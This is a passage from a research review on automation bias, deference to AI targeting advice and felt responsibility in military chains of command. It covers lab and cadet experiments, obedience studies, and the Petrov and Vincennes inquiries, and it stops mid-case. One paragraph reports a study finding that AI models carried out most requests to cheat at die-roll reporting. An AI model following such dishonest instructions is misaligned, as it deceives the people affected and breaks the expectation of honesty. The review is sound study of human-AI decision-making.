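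When the advice arrives probably matters too. Rieger and Manzey found that an aid for inspecting luggage protected people from the effects of time pressure only if its advice came after their own inspection. People who see the advice first may cut their inspection short, whereas people who inspect first have something to compare it with. In the farm case, the analyst saw the software's ranking before she opened the video, and everyone above her saw the label "command post" before any evidence. If the luggage result carries over, that is the less favourable order. But order can't be the whole explanation, because people in the face and tumour experiments formed their own view first and still moved towards the machine more often, or further, when they had less time.

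A time limit also has little effect unless it is shorter than the time needed to check the advice. People usually match two faces in five or six seconds, so a two-second limit constrains them far more than a ten-second one. Difficulty matters for the same reason. Tunstall and Rice found that people who can spot a target at a glance gain little by complying. Lyell and Coiera's 2017 review, *Automation bias and verification complexity*, linked automation bias among people with a single task to machine output that was hard to verify. Tracing an eleven-hour-old radio fix through several databases is much harder than comparing two photographs. Cutting an analyst's time for that from eight minutes to four could therefore do more damage than halving the time for a luggage image, though none of these experiments tested a check like the analyst's.

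Finally, hurried people tend to do whatever is quickest, which isn't always following the aid. In the luggage and face experiments, the advice was already on the screen and accepting it took no effort. The missile planners had to call up a solution from a tool they had barely learned, and some decided that learning it wasn't worth the effort. Under the same deadline, a staff officer might likewise approve a one-line nomination without reading further but ignore a planning tool that takes five minutes to set up.

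### What happens as the advice improves

People seem to process advice differently when it comes from a very reliable source. *Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023) used an air traffic control task in which people spotted aircraft on conflicting paths. They were more accurate with correct advice than when working unaided, and made more errors with incorrect advice. A model fitted to their choices and response times suggested that they treated a low-reliability aid mainly as an adviser, while advice from a high-reliability aid fed directly into their decisions, more so the more they trusted the aid.

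Better systems should make fewer errors, but people may catch a smaller share of those that remain. Suppose a system is wrong in 10% of its recommendations and its users catch half of the errors, so 5 wrong recommendations in every 100 get through. If a new version is wrong only 2% of the time and users catch a tenth of its errors, 1.8 in every 100 get through. That is a large improvement, although users now catch only 0.2 errors per 100 recommendations instead of 5.

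More errors can get through with a more accurate system if users catch a smaller share of them. If users had caught 70% of the errors of a system that was wrong 5% of the time, 1.5 in 100 recommendations would have been uncaught errors, compared with 1.8 for the better system. These catch rates are invented, and the experiments don't show how steeply real ones fall. Still, the catch rate is worth measuring again after each upgrade, because a headquarters that tests only the software would record the new version as safer in both cases.

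### From the laboratory to a headquarters

Mistakes in these experiments had little consequence for the participants, and no laboratory can ethically raise the stakes to those of an air strike. Boussemart and colleagues paid participants ten dollars and offered the best planner a sixty-dollar gift certificate. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that people would check more carefully when lives depend on it. People facing higher stakes took longer to decide, yet they tended to defer to wrong AI advice more often than people facing low stakes, though the difference in deference was not statistically significant.

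Most of these experiments also set a limit of a few seconds per item, which resembles the time pressure of a missile warning more than that of a target nomination. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists usually feel hurried because of the number of cases waiting, not because of a countdown. An analyst with sixty entries in her queue is under the same kind of pressure. Unlike a participant given ten seconds per image, she can spend less time on one entry to have more for another.

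Everyone in these studies also decided alone whether to follow the advice. Nobody had already approved the recommendation, nobody would review it later, and no superior was waiting for an answer. The experiments therefore can't show whether a second reviewer catches errors the first one missed, or whether a junior officer would reject a machine's recommendation that a colonel has endorsed.

No one in these experiments tried to deceive the aid either. Hua and colleagues placed the facial recognition system's errors on pairs of faces that a real system had scored close to the borderline. But an enemy who knows which features the software uses can build decoys that it will misidentify with high confidence, and a person who checks only the doubtful cases would miss them.

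## Experiments and surveys with cadets and officers

The participants in those experiments were mainly students, online volunteers and medical specialists. Officers might be harder to mislead because they train for years to decide under pressure, or easier to mislead because they also learn to rely on their equipment and procedures. Researchers have tested cadets on a task they had already given to civilians, and a few have studied serving personnel.

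### The aircraft task

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave the task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by the shape of the wings and tail. They practised on five pictures with no time limit and found out after each answer whether it was right. Ten test rounds followed, each with three steps:

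1. The participant saw a partly hidden aircraft and called it friendly or enemy, within 10 seconds in the easier rounds and 7 in the harder ones.
2. An AI or a human analyst recommended an answer. The instructions described this adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training.
3. The participant kept the first answer or switched.

In about one in nine rounds, participants received no advice and their first answer was final. The harder rounds allowed less time and also hid more of the aircraft, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes.

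The researchers randomly decided whether the advice was right, so even the "extensively tested" AI was right only about half the time. Participants did not know this.

Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to depend on how much people knew about it, so they combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index. With other factors held constant, people at the bottom of the index switched their answers after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for people with some background and fell to 16% for those at the top. The researchers compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding. They interpret this pattern to mean that complete beginners are slightly averse to AI, people who know a little rely on it too much, and the most knowledgeable come closest to relying on it as much as they should.

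Switching rates alone can't establish that, because someone who switches more often accepts more advice, both correct and wrong. Better evidence comes from people who had done badly during practice. As their AI background increased, the share of their switches that corrected an error instead of creating one rose from about 50% to nearly 70%.

### West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The results below on following advice come from the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture.

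| | Matched public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all trials with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of trials with wrong AI advice (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice, as a share of all trials with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The 3.9% and the 8.3% both measure how often cadets followed wrong advice. The 3.9% is 20 errors in all 516 trials, but the advice was correct in about half of those trials, making this error impossible. Excluding the trials with correct advice gives 20 errors in about 258, or 7.8%. The published 8.3% comes from a regression that also adjusts for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge of and trust in AI. The higher figure is the relevant one for a headquarters that wants to know how often a cadet would follow a wrong recommendation.

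Kahn and colleagues label the last row "algorithm aversion" and conclude that the cadets were as prone to it as the public. But the row probably includes many people who agreed with the AI. Its 516 trials are close to the 524 expected if the count covered every easy round with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9). If it did, cadets did not follow correct advice in 229 of about 258 trials, or almost nine in ten. However, a cadet whose first answer was right had nothing to change when the AI confirmed it.

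If participants' first answers were right as often as during practice, 77 of every 100 correct recommendations to cadets would have confirmed their answer and 23 would have contradicted it. The cadets would have rejected about 12 of those 23. The public would have rejected about 38 of the 48 that contradicted their answers. These figures are only illustrative, because practice scores may not carry over to timed rounds with hidden features, but they show that two groups with the same overall percentage could treat corrections very differently. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, without distrusting the machine.

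By the same reasoning, the cadets' resistance to wrong advice is more impressive. With only two possible answers, wrong advice contradicts only people who were right to begin with, and cadets were probably right more often.

The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested the adviser was said to be. They switched in 8.5% of trials when the instructions described it as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, while the public switched about equally often in both cases. This habit is useful if the description is true, but it didn't help in the experiment because both kinds of adviser were right half the time. A vendor's claims could mislead a real staff in the same way.

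Kahn and colleagues report overall switching rates of 14% for cadets and 23% for the public in one place, and 6.5% and 11.6% in another, without reconciling them. Cadets switched much less often than the public in both sets.

### Whether education made the difference

Kahn and colleagues did not test the effect of training, because they neither measured the cadets before and after a course nor compared trained cadets with untrained ones. They think the cadets' education probably helped but say they cannot prove it. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) still presented the result as good news about training.

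The two groups differed in many other ways. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were far more common. The public came from nine countries, and the cadets from a single academy that selects its students. Among the cadets, 59% had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, compared with 36% of the public. The cadets were also volunteers, and fewer than half of the 529 invited completed the survey. Kahn and colleagues argue that identifying these aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI had probably not changed much in three years.

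The practice scores suggest a simpler explanation. The public did barely better than guessing, even with unlimited time and feedback after every picture, so many of them may not have understood the task or may not have been trying. People who can't do a task have good reason to take advice. The cadets' advantage persisted in the regression that adjusted for practice scores, which counts against this explanation. But five two-way choices are a poor measure of skill, because someone who guesses every time has an even chance of getting at least three right, so the adjustment probably removed only part of the difference.

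The regression also gives some reason to doubt that knowing about AI protected the cadets, because participants with more AI background followed wrong advice no less often. The analysis tested for a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed a curve like the one Horowitz and Kahn found. If there was no such curve, the remaining explanations include other parts of a military education, such as practice in deciding under pressure, and the way West Point chooses its cadets. Giving the task in the same month to new cadets, final-year cadets and similar students at civilian universities would help separate these explanations.

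Even if education helps individuals, it may help less in a headquarters. Like the participants in the laboratory experiments, the cadets worked alone, outside any chain of command. Kahn and colleagues point out that standard procedures can instruct staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. A well-calibrated officer who followed such a procedure would make the same errors as a gullible one. Kahn and colleagues suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory.

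### Simulated decisions to kill

People deferred to a machine much more often in a simulation of drone strikes. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. After a robot agreed or disagreed with them, they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers had first shown them pictures of children and of the destruction a drone strike causes.

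The robot disagreed at random in half of the twelve rounds. In the first experiment, 135 students reversed their identification in 58.3% of disagreements. Their initial answers were right 72.1% of the time, but accuracy fell to 53.8% when the robot disagreed. In the second, 423 adults recruited online reversed theirs in 67.3% of disagreements, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

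These rates look far higher than those in the aircraft task partly because Holbrook and colleagues counted only disagreements. The 9,000 adults in the aircraft task switched in 23% of all rounds with advice. The advice was random, so it contradicted their first answer half the time. If hardly anyone switched after the adviser agreed with them, they switched in a little under half of disagreements.

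Participants in the drone task could not check the robot's advice. The symbol was no longer visible, and nobody told them after a round who had been right. Accepting advice in that position makes sense if the source is better at the task, and the online participants believed the robot was. They rated its ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85, although they had no evidence for this and the robot had told them it could make mistakes. Its humanlike appearance mattered little. People reversed their decisions 65.1% of the time even with a plain machine that gave its verdicts in a text box.

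In both experiments, participants were less willing to change their minds when they had identified civilians than when they had identified enemies. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may resist bad advice to harm someone more than bad advice to hold back. This resistance would protect civilians near a target such as the farm, but it would not help a ship's crew whose system had wrongly classified an incoming missile as harmless.

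Neither experiment recruited a military sample, and Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedures. Participants could also take as long as they liked to answer after seeing the photographs. The results therefore show how people behave when they are unsure, but not how a deadline would change that behavior.

People may ignore AI software when they are confident in their own judgement. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) had participants decide whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without software that labelled objects on the screen. The labels had no significant effect on choices in simple scenes, where participants felt sure of what they saw. In an article for the Australian Army Research Centre, the team observed that both optimists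 and pessimists about such tools assume military personnel will pay attention to them.

Confidence could explain much of the difference between these studies. In the first drone experiment, participants who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had rated their confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who changed it. In the aircraft task, people with perfect practice scores switched after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for people who had got every practice picture wrong.

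If the same is true in a chain of command, the people furthest from the evidence should be the most likely to defer. In the farm case, the analyst could form her own view from the drone video, while the commander had little evidence to weigh against the label "command post". All the experiments described here gave participants something to look at or think about before the advice arrived, so they may understate how much commanders defer.

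### Serving personnel in Israel

The largest of the military experiments found the opposite of automation bias. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI targeting system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI, Shereshevsky explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). The gap was widest when the expected collateral damage was high, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

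This is strong evidence that military personnel do not automatically prefer a machine's recommendation to a person's. Whether the participants were right to be cautious about the AI depends on whether it was less reliable than the human officers they preferred.

Comparing responses to two sources also can't show whether people examined either source's recommendations. Suppose participants approve 80% of the strikes a human analyst recommends and 70% of those an AI recommends, without checking the grounds for any of them. They trust the AI less than the analyst but defer to both. An experiment could detect this by mixing wrong recommendations with correct ones and counting how many of each participants approve.

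That design would also show whether the extra detail helped. The researchers say the detail led participants to evaluate the AI's recommendations more thoughtfully. But closing the gap with human intelligence is an improvement only if people become better at telling good targets from bad ones. If they approve more AI-recommended strikes on good and bad targets alike, civilians could be worse off. Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

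### What officers say and what cadets do

Surveys of US officers show similar caution. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko surveyed officers attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which educate senior officers. In an article for the Modern War Institute, he wrote that he varied nine features of AI-enhanced military technologies, such as how commanders would use them and who would oversee them, to estimate how much each feature affected the officers' trust.

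*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports that the officers trusted AI more when it had a non-lethal purpose, was more precise, and came with some human control and international oversight. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports that, overall, they doubted the merits of teaming up with machines in a hypothetical war against a major power. Lushenko and Robert Sparrow also surveyed US cadets for *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024). According to Kahn and colleagues, this work shows that military respondents trust AI in theory but are conservative about how forces should use and oversee it.

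Lushenko argues that his results contradict claims that service members defer uncritically to machines. A survey of opinions can't settle that question, because an officer may sincerely want strict human control and still approve a recommendation without scrutiny after reviewing dozens in the same shift. Lushenko (2023) also warned, in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, that officers can approve systems they do not trust.

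Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, recorded what cadets said about a machine and what they did after hearing its advice. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked in a simulated command centre with either a robot or a human adviser. They then had to choose whom to sacrifice in a war, with options ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians (6 million deaths) to sacrificing all the civilians to save all the soldiers (4 million deaths). After they answered, the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians.

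Almost half of the cadets changed their answer: 20 of the 41 with a robot adviser and 10 of the 21 with a human one. The adviser then recommended the opposite, which was to minimise civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answer again. Just over half of the 30 returned to their original answer.

Several cadets with the robot adviser wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, yet the robot-adviser group as a whole moved as often as the group with a human adviser. A survey of the cadets' trust would have predicted the group's behaviour poorly. The group totals do not show whether the cadets who voiced distrust were among those who moved.

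Cadets may have changed their answers after the advice for reasons other than deference. The adviser's recommendation came with the reason that it would lead to fewer deaths, and many cadets repeated that reason in their explanations. Some might have changed their minds because they were asked again, and the experiment had no comparison group that answered repeatedly without advice. In at most 8% of the explanations, cadets said in effect that they were just following the adviser. One cadet did describe the recommendation as a request, using the project's acronym for the adviser: "I adjusted my answer to follow the SIEMA's request of minimizing death".

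## Experiments on obedience and felt responsibility

The cadet who wrote of following a machine's "request" had received only advice and was free to ignore it, whereas an executor in a chain of command receives an order. Psychologists have studied the effect of orders since the 1960s, mostly without machines, and have measured both whether people obey and how responsible they feel. Someone can feel little responsibility despite being legally and morally to blame, or feel very responsible despite having done nothing wrong.

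### Milgram's experiments

In 1961, Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, began recruiting volunteers for what he said was a study of memory. Each volunteer was told to give a man in another room an electric shock for every wrong answer, moving up one switch at a time from 15 to 450 volts. The man was Milgram's accomplice, and the shocks were fake. If a volunteer hesitated, the experimenter told him to go on, using up to four increasingly firm phrases. In the version Milgram published in 1963, 26 of 40 men continued to 450 volts.

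In a later variant, a second accomplice pressed the switches while the volunteer did other parts of the task, and 37 of 40 volunteers stayed to the end. Most people in a targeting chain are in a similar position. The analyst, the targeting officer and the lawyer in the farm case each contributed to the strike, but none released the bomb.

Milgram's explanation was an "agentic shift", in which people who obey come to see themselves as instruments of the authority and regard the authority as responsible. *Obedience induces agentic shifts* points out a difficulty with the evidence for this, since people who have just hurt someone have a motive to say they were only following orders, whether or not they felt that way at the time.

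Diana Baumrind objected in 1964 that Milgram had deceived his volunteers and caused them severe distress. Gina Perry and colleagues reanalysed Milgram's follow-up questionnaires in 2020 and found that volunteers who believed the shocks were real were more likely to stop, so the headline figure probably overstates how many people would knowingly hurt a stranger. But obedience was still common decades later. In Jerry Burger's partial replication, published in 2009, 70% were ready to go on after the 150-volt switch, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's matching version.

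Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that the volunteers continued because they identified with the scientist and thought the research worthwhile, not because they were obeying orders. The fourth phrase, "You have no other choice, you must go on", was the closest to an order, and nobody in Burger's study continued after hearing it. But only people who had already resisted three times heard it, so they may have stopped because they were the most reluctant.

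Milgram's volunteers also differed from an executor in what they knew. In most versions of the experiment, they heard protests from the man they thought they were shocking, and many objected before continuing, so they were acting against their own doubts. An executor can defer without having any doubts. The pilot over the farm, for example, hears no protest and has little reason to think anything is wrong.

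### Measuring the sense of agency

People may misreport how responsible they felt, so many psychologists use an indirect measure of the sense of agency, the feeling of causing an action and its result. A participant presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later, and estimates the delay. People tend to judge the delay as shorter when they pressed the key voluntarily than when something else moved their finger, such as a magnetic pulse to the brain. Psychologists call this effect intentional binding and usually interpret a shorter estimate as a stronger sense of agency.

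In 2016, Emilie Caspar and her co-workers studied coercion by asking participants to estimate the delay between their keypress and a tone. Participants could earn money by giving another participant a real, painful shock or a financial penalty. In one condition they chose freely, and in the other the experimenter told them what to do. *Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018) reports that in one of those experiments the average estimate was 367 milliseconds after a free choice and 426 after an order. Participants also rated themselves less responsible under orders, and their brains responded less strongly to the tone.

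The 2018 experiment tested whether the person giving an order gains the agency that the person obeying it loses. Thirty-six women, in groups of three, took turns as commander, agent and victim. The agent pressed the key, either by choice or on the commander's order. Each shock earned €0.05 for the woman who chose it, and when that was the commander, the agent earned €0.05 too. The results below cover the 35 women whose delay estimates were usable.

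| Role | Rated own responsibility | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Agent choosing freely | 89% | 437 ms |
| Agent under orders | 41% | 487 ms |
| Commander giving orders | 81.5% | 477 ms |
| Commander only watching | not asked | 475 ms |

Orders lengthened the agents' time estimates by 50 milliseconds, but commanders gave almost the same estimates whether they ordered the shock or watched someone else choose it. Caspar and colleagues conclude that neither person felt agency for the result. In their ratings, however, commanders said they felt highly responsible. They ordered slightly more shocks than they gave when acting freely as agents (31.6 against 29.2 out of 60).

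The ratings for commander and ordered agent add up to more than 100%, so participants did not treat responsibility as a fixed quantity passed from one person to another. The 41% also does not measure how responsible the agents actually were. The agents could see the victim across the table and knew what the key did.

A chain of command often has people between the commander and the executor. In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (2022), Caspar and another team added a role for someone who only passed the order on. Intentional binding did not differ between commanders and intermediaries, whether a person or a robot delivered the shock. In brain scans, both groups showed weaker activity in regions linked to empathy than people who delivered the shock themselves.

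Soldiers follow orders as part of their job, which might make them more or less sensitive to coercion. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (Caspar et al., 2020) compared military participants with civilians. Participants either chose freely whether to give shocks or followed orders to give them from an officer or a civilian. The results suggested that working in a strict hierarchy is associated with a weaker sense of agency in general, although more fully trained officers had a stronger one. As with the West Point cadets, the comparison can't separate the effects of training from those of selection.

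### The dispute over intentional binding

The commanders' results could mean that giving an order produces little sense of agency, or that intentional binding depends on moving one's own finger, which the commanders never did.

Some psychologists doubt that intentional binding measures agency at all. Marc Buehner argued in 2012 that people judge any cause and its effect as closer together in time than they are, and he found some binding even when a machine pressed the button. In 2019, Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues found similar binding when participants pressed a button and when they only watched a virtual hand press it. If these critics are right, a longer estimate of the interval between action and effect after an order need not mean that the person felt less like the author of the action.

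By contrast, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) found in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* that people's delay estimates closely matched what they said about their own control. But this agreement may not always hold when a machine is involved. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (2026) reports a link between binding and the sense of agency in pairs of people acting together, but not in human-computer pairs.

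*Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* argues that this research has concentrated on physical movements and neglected the earlier stage when people form a decision, which generative AI influences. An AI recommendation changes how a target gets onto the list but doesn't change the pilot's button press. Ratings of responsibility are therefore probably more informative in this setting than delay estimates, even though people may not answer candidly.

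### When the machine takes over, gives orders or receives them

Several well-known experiments put the machine in a role other than adviser, so their results carry over only in part.

Berberian and colleagues had thirteen people at a French aerospace laboratory, none with particular expertise in flying, steer a simulated aircraft around other traffic. At the lowest level of automation, participants chose a new heading, set it with a wheel and pressed a button to engage it. The computer then took over choosing the heading, then setting it, and finally pressing the button. With each step the computer took over, participants estimated longer delays and said they had less to do with the result.

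The two middle levels come closest to the executor's position, because a person carried out what the computer had chosen. People felt less agency at these levels even though they made the same final button press as before. Their position resembles that of a pilot who presses the release switch after others have picked the target, the weapon and the aim point. But the participants had done less, so their lower ratings were accurate and don't show that automation makes people underrate their part.

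At the University of Manitoba in 2013, a small humanoid robot or a human experimenter told people to keep renaming computer files, a deliberately dull task. With the robot, 46% continued to the end, compared with 86% with the human. In 2023, Tomasz Grzyb, Konrad Maj and Dariusz Doliński replaced Milgram's experimenter with a robot, and 90% of participants pressed every switch they were told to, the same share as with a human. Tossell and colleagues cite such work as evidence that robots can command obedience comparable to that of human authorities. The groups were small, and participants could reasonably assume that the researchers approved of the robot's instructions. In a targeting chain, the machine's output reaches the executor as an officer's order, so these experiments provide little evidence of how executors respond to it.

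In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people according to the die rolls they reported, so lying earned more. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, and about 75% were honest when they had to write explicit rules for a machine to report them. Only about 15% were honest when they used a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", which let them get the machine to cheat without telling it how.

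The parallel in a headquarters is a commander who sets a system to produce more targets without specifying what evidence it may ignore. No one in the experiment corresponds to the executor who receives the result, but the experiment does suggest one advantage of human executors. People who wrote instructions in ordinary language did not detectably ask machines to cheat more than they asked humans. But the AI models carried out most requests for full cheating (79% for one model and 98% for three others, without added safeguards), while human agents refused much more often, even though refusing cost them money.

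In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026), participants also gave instructions to a computer. They showed binding for the computer's immediate response but not for the final outcome. They still judged that they had caused the outcome if it was meaningful and their instruction had been specific. A commander who orders a strike on a particular building might therefore feel more responsible than one who approves a general setting, but this is a guess until someone tests it with officers.

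### Advice from a machine

Experiments at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels come closest to the situation of receiving an AI recommendation. In *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023), 31 cadets played drone operators looking at a radar grid. Sparing an enemy would lead to five allied deaths, and attacking might kill allies nearby. With 20 allies at a 20% risk, for example, an attack would kill four on average, one fewer than sparing the enemy. In one block of trials, the cadets had only basic help with distances. In another they also saw a gauge of the risk, and in a third the system recommended whether to attack.

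On a scale from −100 to 100, the cadets rated their responsibility at 84 with basic help, 72 with the gauge and 59 with the recommendation. Their choices changed far less. They picked the option with the lowest expected losses in 94.1% of trials with basic help and 95.8% with the recommendation, a difference that was not statistically significant. Two-thirds of the trials had an obvious answer, which makes the overall change look smaller. If the cadets did equally well on those trials with both kinds of help, they picked the best option in about 84% of the hard trials with basic help and 89% with the recommendation.

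The cadets felt much less responsible even though their decisions were nearly the same as before, so a fall in felt responsibility is weak evidence that someone has stopped thinking. The cadets also rated their responsibility only once per block, at the end, when they knew exactly how much help they had received and may have guessed what the researchers expected.

Intentional binding did not change with the level of help. It was weaker in hard trials than in easy ones, but *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), a later study by the same team, found a stronger implicit sense of agency in hard trials. This inconsistency is another reason to be cautious about the measure. The ratings were more consistent, and in the later study they fell whether the AI leaned towards attacking or holding fire.

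The drop was much smaller when participants rated each decision separately. In their experiment on time limits, Salatino and colleagues gave 36 cadets and officers either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack. The average responsibility rating was 75.2 without AI advice and 69.1 with it, on the same 200-point scale. Shortening the time limit lowered the average from 73.3 to 70.8. Both differences were statistically significant but not large.

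In *Split-Second Decisions*, an AI gave cadets and officers some advice that was obviously wrong. They made the wrong choices it recommended more often than they did without AI support, but a tighter deadline did not increase this effect. They again felt less responsible with the AI, especially when hurried, although they seemed to adjust their sense of responsibility when its advice was wrong. A deadline may therefore weaken felt responsibility without increasing reliance on the AI.

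All four comparisons are between AI advice and no advice, so they cannot show whether a human adviser would have lowered the ratings just as much.

### Human advice, AI advice and the executor

The few studies that compare human and AI sources have conflicting results. In *Following wrong suggestions*, Beretta, Zancanaro and Lepri (2019) asked people to imagine buying the wrong phone on the advice of a shop clerk or an algorithm. People felt less responsible after the algorithm's advice (6.6 out of 10) than after the clerk's (8.4). This evidence is thin because the researchers kept only 38 of 85 participants, the difference was significant in only one of two scenarios, and regret, guilt and disappointment did not differ.

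Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found the opposite in larger samples. Participants imagined that something had gone wrong while they were processing bank loans with a teammate, but weren't told whose fault it was. They rated their own responsibility 7 to 10 points higher on a 100-point scale when the teammate was an AI. The researchers think this is because people see an AI as having less freedom to act, which leaves the human as the one who could have decided otherwise. The AI in these scenarios shared the work, though, unlike a decision-support system, which only gives advice.

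Outside observers also seem to hold machines less responsible. *Capable but Amoral?* (Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues, 2022) found that participants in a drone task accepted an AI expert's advice and decisions more often than a human expert's, yet considered the AI less responsible and assigned part of the responsibility to its programmers and sellers. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), observers shifted about two points more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI when someone had followed the advice, but they did not punish people any less for following a human's advice than an AI's.

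None of these experiments includes an executor whose commander relied on advice. Whether executors feel less responsible when that advice came from an AI seems to be an open question. They might feel more responsible if they think a machine can't carry responsibility, or less if they think it is more capable than any analyst and so left them nothing to judge. The source might also make no difference, because an order alone cut ratings from 89% to 41% in the experiment with shocks.

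A direct test would give every executor the same order and evidence and vary only what they are told about who identified the target. A commander would order a simulated strike and tell some executors that an analyst had identified the target and others that an AI system had. A third group would be told nothing, since real pilots may not know the source. Some of the identifications would be wrong. Executors could take a few seconds to open a file containing the contrary evidence, and they could query or refuse the order. Half would work under a tight deadline. Another group would receive the same advice without an order and decide for themselves, to separate the effect of the order from that of the advice.

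Researchers would need about 100 executors in each of two groups, several times the size of the Brussels samples, to have an 80% chance of detecting a moderate difference (0.4 standard deviations) between them. They should record how often executors open the file and refuse wrong orders as well as how responsible they feel, because these can differ. An executor might feel fully responsible for a strike he had no way to check, or almost no responsibility for one when the contrary evidence was one click away.

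## Accident inquiries from early warning and air defence, 1983 to 2003

Inquiries into past incidents can reconstruct, sometimes second by second, what people of different ranks did when they faced a possible attack. The machines in the cases below followed rules written by engineers rather than rules learned from data.

### Petrov and the five missiles

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the centre near Moscow that ran the Soviet early-warning satellites. A satellite signalled that the United States had launched a missile, and the computer then reported four more. According to Russia Matters, Petrov had about ten minutes to decide. He correctly told his superiors that the alarm was false.

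Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives Stanislav Petrov's reasons for judging the 1983 alarm false. Mainly, he expected a real American attack to be a barrage large enough to cripple the Soviet Union, not five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, and the more reliable ground radar showed nothing unusual. The radar would have picked up missiles only some minutes later, so the lack of a radar detection was weak evidence at first. He had better grounds for distrusting the satellites. He spent most of his working time fine-tuning the warning system's software, and the military had put the system into service in late 1982 before it was fully ready, according to *Nuclear Near Miss*, on Johnson's Russia List.

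The analyst Pavel Podvig disputes the popular account that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war. An article held by the National Security Archive describes Petrov's job as alerting his superiors for an immediate counterstrike. Podvig writes on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), that the computer sent its alarm up the chain of command automatically, and that at least three more command centres would have assessed it. Even if they had all believed it, he argues, the Soviet Union would not have launched missiles until nuclear weapons had exploded on its territory. The General Staff would at most have issued a preliminary command to make its forces ready. Podvig still thinks that Petrov made a good and courageous call, and that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm.

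There is evidence for the alarm besides Petrov's word. Podvig cites a semi-official Russian account that mentions it, though with a date in July, and adds that the defence minister had a "stern conversation" with the system's chief designer. Petrov's reasons, however, come from what he told journalists and historians years later. Podvig sees no reason to doubt him, but Petrov knew by then that he had been right, and he may have remembered his reasons as clearer than they were that night.

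### USS Vincennes and Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack that weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used. Iran Air Flight 655 took off from there 27 minutes late, bound for Dubai with about 290 people on board. Vincennes tracked it with Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers, displays and weapons.

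Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). His team compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes. Times below are in GMT and distances are in nautical miles.

| Time | Aegis data on the aircraft | What the crew believed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles away, sending a code that airliners use | An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
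| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, same code | The identification supervisor reported a military code associated with Iranian F-14s |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The air-warfare officer told headquarters that the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away; someone else called out that it might be an airliner |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | The captain held fire, because the ship had detected no radar signals from a fighter |
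| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Crew members began reporting that the aircraft was descending |
| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | The ship fired two missiles |

Captain Rogers learned of the possible threat less than four minutes before he decided to fire. The reports that the aircraft was descending began only 20 to 30 seconds before that decision, although it was climbing the whole time.

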